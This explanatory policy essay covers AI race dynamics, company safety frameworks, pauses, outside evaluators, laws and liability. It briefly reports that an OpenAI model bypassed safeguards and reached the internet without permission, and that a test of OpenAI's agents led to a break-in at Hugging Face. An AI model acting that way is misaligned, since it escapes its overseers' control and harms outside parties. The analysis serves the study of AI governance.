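*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

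A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it does not mind who wins safely.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it also adds a risk of ε to the 1/n of races it would have won anyway. These effects balance when

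s = µ/(en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With µ = 1, two bitter rivals each choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. The formulas for better-informed teams give higher figures:

| Teams and enmity (µ = 1) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
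| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, e = 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cannot slow down without risking its lead. The race is safer when skill matters more (a larger µ), because a team then gains less by skimping on precautions.

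Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a team that publicly commits itself to complete safety, but their rules show what would happen. Take two bitter rivals who do not know their capabilities, with µ = 1. The careful team wins only if its capability exceeds its rival's by more than 1 − s, where s is the rival's safety. The chance of that is s²/2, so the rival chooses s to maximise

s(1 − s²/2)

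The best safety level to commit to is about 0.82. The rival then wins two-thirds of the time, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%, because the rival can stay ahead while giving up less safety. If the rival did not believe the commitment and kept its own safety level at 0.5, the chance of disaster would fall only to 44%.

With five teams, one team's commitment lowers the chance of disaster only from 80% to 75%, because the other four are still racing one another. The careful team also has almost no chance of winning. One firm's restraint therefore matters far more when it has one close rival than when it has four.

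Real competition is less stark because AI companies release new systems every few months, several of them share the market, and they can correct some mistakes. Precautions may even attract customers, since a business has good reason to prefer an agent that rarely cheats. But the model assumes that the winner loses everything in a disaster, so a firm that bears only part of the damage would take more risks than these figures suggest.

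### When one release is enough

Firms can release too much even if they care only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a harmful action that any member of a group could take alone. If each of N firms has a probability p of wrongly judging a release to be beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

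1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If ten firms each independently have a 10% chance of releasing in error, the chance that at least one does so is 65%. If one firm gives up the option of releasing, that chance falls only to 61%. If all ten halve their chance of error, it falls to 40%.

The calculation assumes that the firms make their mistakes independently and that a single release does all the harm. Developers run similar tests and read one another's reports, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If all ten always made the same mistake, the chance would be 10%. The assumption about a single release fits open weights best, because nobody can recall them. For example, Connor Leahy's decision not to publish a copy of GPT-2 achieved little because the group at Brown University published theirs.

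Bostrom and colleagues recommend that a firm consider why others have held back. If several firms could release a similar model and only one wants to, that firm has probably overestimated the benefits. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support their advice.

The curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's agreement, because one member who wrongly thinks the plan is harmful can block it. For example, a joint pause by ten AI companies could fail because one of them refused.

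### Competition in the companies' own rules

Since 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

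The last condition still ties OpenAI's standard to its least careful competitor. If that competitor had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and remain more protective. The limit on overall risk would have to prevent this, and OpenAI also judges whether that limit is met.

Anthropic once appeared to promise more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, point out that a footnote had always allowed exceptions:

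| Version of Anthropic's policy | If its safeguards are inadequate | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| **1.0** (September 2023) | It pauses | It may loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe |
| **2.0 to 2.2** (from October 2024) | It pauses | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
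| **3.0** (February 2026) | It no longer promises to pause | It keeps a basic set of safeguards, and adds stronger ones if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the federal government had done little about AI safety, and no company could achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while others continued, less responsible developers would take the lead.

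Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with an agreement to publish its safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report that also covers some unreleased models. Williams and Freund at first disliked the change. A pause would have been a credible warning because it required a sacrifice, whereas a company can report a high risk and release the model anyway. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own promises. They later viewed the change more favorably because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. The old rules had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

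The revision also removed references to cyber operations. Six weeks later, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

Anthropic has since amended the policy several times. Version 3.1 made clearer that Anthropic is free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July 8, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In the race model, a rival becomes more careful only if it believes that the other team will hold back. Being free to pause is much weaker than promising to pause, so it gives rivals little reason to believe that Anthropic will.

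### Companies that slowed down anyway

Anthropic used that freedom in November 2026. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it postponed pre-training its next model until at least January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment. It was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision.

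OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them bypassed safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that slowing down hurt their competitive position. Investors do not seem to have worried much about Anthropic's delay, since its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, although one morning's price is weak evidence.

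So a firm can hold back despite competition, but competition may limit how long it does. Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers can use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try 14 days on its own. The difference suggests how much longer a willing company would wait if its rivals had to wait too.

One company's restraint can also spread. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. There is some evidence of imitation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first, and by early 2026 they were among 11 companies that had done so. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's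 call to slow down*, reports that when Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to move faster, and that its own safeguards are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei accepts that a leading company speeds up the whole field, and that a trailing company can also set an example, though he thinks a less effective one.

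### How much time a delay buys

Even if a rival will eventually release a similar model, a delay gives people time to prepare. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls this the "defenders window". *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) uses the phrase for the period when advanced AI can help defenders before attackers widely have the same abilities.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but its lead over OpenAI was short. By July, US officials had decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI could still put safeguards around its model, but one firm's restraint loses more of its effect when criminals can download a comparable model and remove its safeguards.

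In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Two months earlier, the research group Epoch AI had estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open model with similar hacking skills would have appeared between early October and early November. Anthropic restricted access for nine weeks, much less time than the gap, so the restriction could have helped defenders if they used the time.

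They seem to have found flaws much faster than they fixed them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by the security company VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public record of flaws found with AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% had a recorded fix by November, months after the restriction ended.

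The record may understate the benefit, because maintainers may have fixed the most dangerous flaws first or fixed some without updating the record. Large companies can also work much faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, according to Krebs on Security. A small volunteer project may need money and programmers more than another month's warning.

The gap may also depend on whether the leading companies release their models, because developers of open models can learn from closed ones through distillation. If the leaders keep a model private, their followers may take longer to match it, so a delay could provide more time than the usual gap suggests.

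### Who should judge whether control is sufficient

A company knows its model best and can stop a release at once, but it profits from going ahead. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework", because it sets its own safety goals, judges its progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports.

Outside assessors can check a company's work, but usually on the company's terms. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, examined GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without the usual safeguards, but METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report (METR, 2026). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies shared their most capable internal models but decided which non-public information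 METR could reveal.

Amodei wants evaluators to work inside companies with "employee-like access", and Anthropic has begun to let them in. But unless evaluators are allowed to publish unfavorable findings, the public still has to rely on the company to disclose them.

They also need employees who will talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI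 says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. But the three researchers wrote that they feared what the company said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. If so, assessors will learn less from the remaining staff. Clear written rules about what employees may tell an assessor would protect both the company's secrets and the employees.

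### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises all three, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). China already has rules that apply before release.

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
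| **New York's RAISE Act** | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| **Illinois's SB 315** | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| **China's generative AI rules** | August 2023 | Assess security and register with the authorities before offering certain services to the public |

The California and New York laws let the developer decide whether to release a model. They make it easier to see whether a company follows its own rules, but they do not stop it from writing weak ones. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover. An annual audit in Illinois may also come too late for a particular model, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months apart.

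The main duties in California and New York apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare reports that start-ups still doubt that such exemptions spare them the cost of complying. A smaller company could also publish the weights of a dangerous model without having to meet those duties.

Chinese officials can delay a chatbot's public release. Under a technical standard, developers should test whether the model refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. Many of the forbidden questions are political, so passing the test partly shows that the state can control what people read. The rules do not cover models that companies use only in-house, and they have not stopped Chinese companies from publishing open weights that people elsewhere can download.

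The US government has also held models back, but without a settled procedure. Fortune reported that the government, acting with few rules and little transparency, forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide the model into restricted tiers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that government should be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. A law that set out the conditions for blocking a model would let companies prepare for such a decision and challenge a bad one.

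### Whether liability makes firms more careful

Courts can make a company pay for harm, which gives the company a reason to prevent it. But a supplier may instead stop supplying useful customers. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied what happened when patients with faulty jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied the material. The implant maker, Vitek, had gone bankrupt in 1990, so DuPont was the company with money left. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants.

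Some suppliers then stopped selling to implant makers. After 1990, patenting of other implants, such as heart valves, fell by 36% relative to other medical devices. Galasso and Luo found no significant fall in the suppliers' own innovation, since implants were a small part of their business. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers that took no part in designing or making implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they did not subtract the benefit of preventing any injuries the change avoided.

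An AI developer could face the same choice. Suppose it earns $2 million a year from medical start-ups and expects a 1% chance each year of a $1 billion claim over their products. Its expected loss is $10 million a year, so it would stop serving them even if patients gained far more than that. Galasso and Luo consider AI a natural setting for this problem because its harms are hard to predict and many businesses that use it are small enough to go bankrupt.

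Liability does not always discourage innovation. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies that found more research or patenting, on average, where liability was higher, partly because companies looked for safer designs. Their later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that leading medical-device firms introduced fewer new products in categories that attracted lawsuits, but did not slow their patenting.

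DuPont also had much less control over an implant than a developer has over a hosted model. The developer can monitor customers, add safeguards and withdraw the model, so holding it liable for carelessness gives it a reason to do so. Once the developer publishes the weights, its level of control is closer to DuPont's.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The break-in happened during a test of OpenAI's agents, so a company can face a lawsuit over the behaviour of a model it has not released.

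Amodei argues, and Mowshowitz agrees, that companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI laws, but that liability alone is not enough. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages gives it less reason to take precautions against a catastrophe that would bankrupt it anyway.

### Shared thresholds

Firms that fear losing ground by holding back alone could agree to stop at the same point. In June 2026 OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not "private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By September it was also offering to work with other companies on voluntary standards, with or without government support.

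On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety improved. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI did not say where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check.

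Companies would also need a common measure of progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Companies would have to test their models on the same text, since some text is easier to predict.

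Perplexity is a poor guide to particular dangers, since later training may make a model better at hacking without much improving its prediction of ordinary text. OpenAI therefore proposes using perplexity alongside other tests.

An agreement between competitors to slow down might break competition law, so Amodei wants an exemption from American antitrust rules. Even with an exemption, an agreement among American companies would not bind the Chinese developers that are only months behind.

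In the race model, if companies publish their progress without agreeing to stop, each learns how close its rivals are, which can make the race more dangerous. But they cannot enforce an agreement to stop at a shared threshold unless they, or an assessor they all trust, can tell when a company has crossed it.
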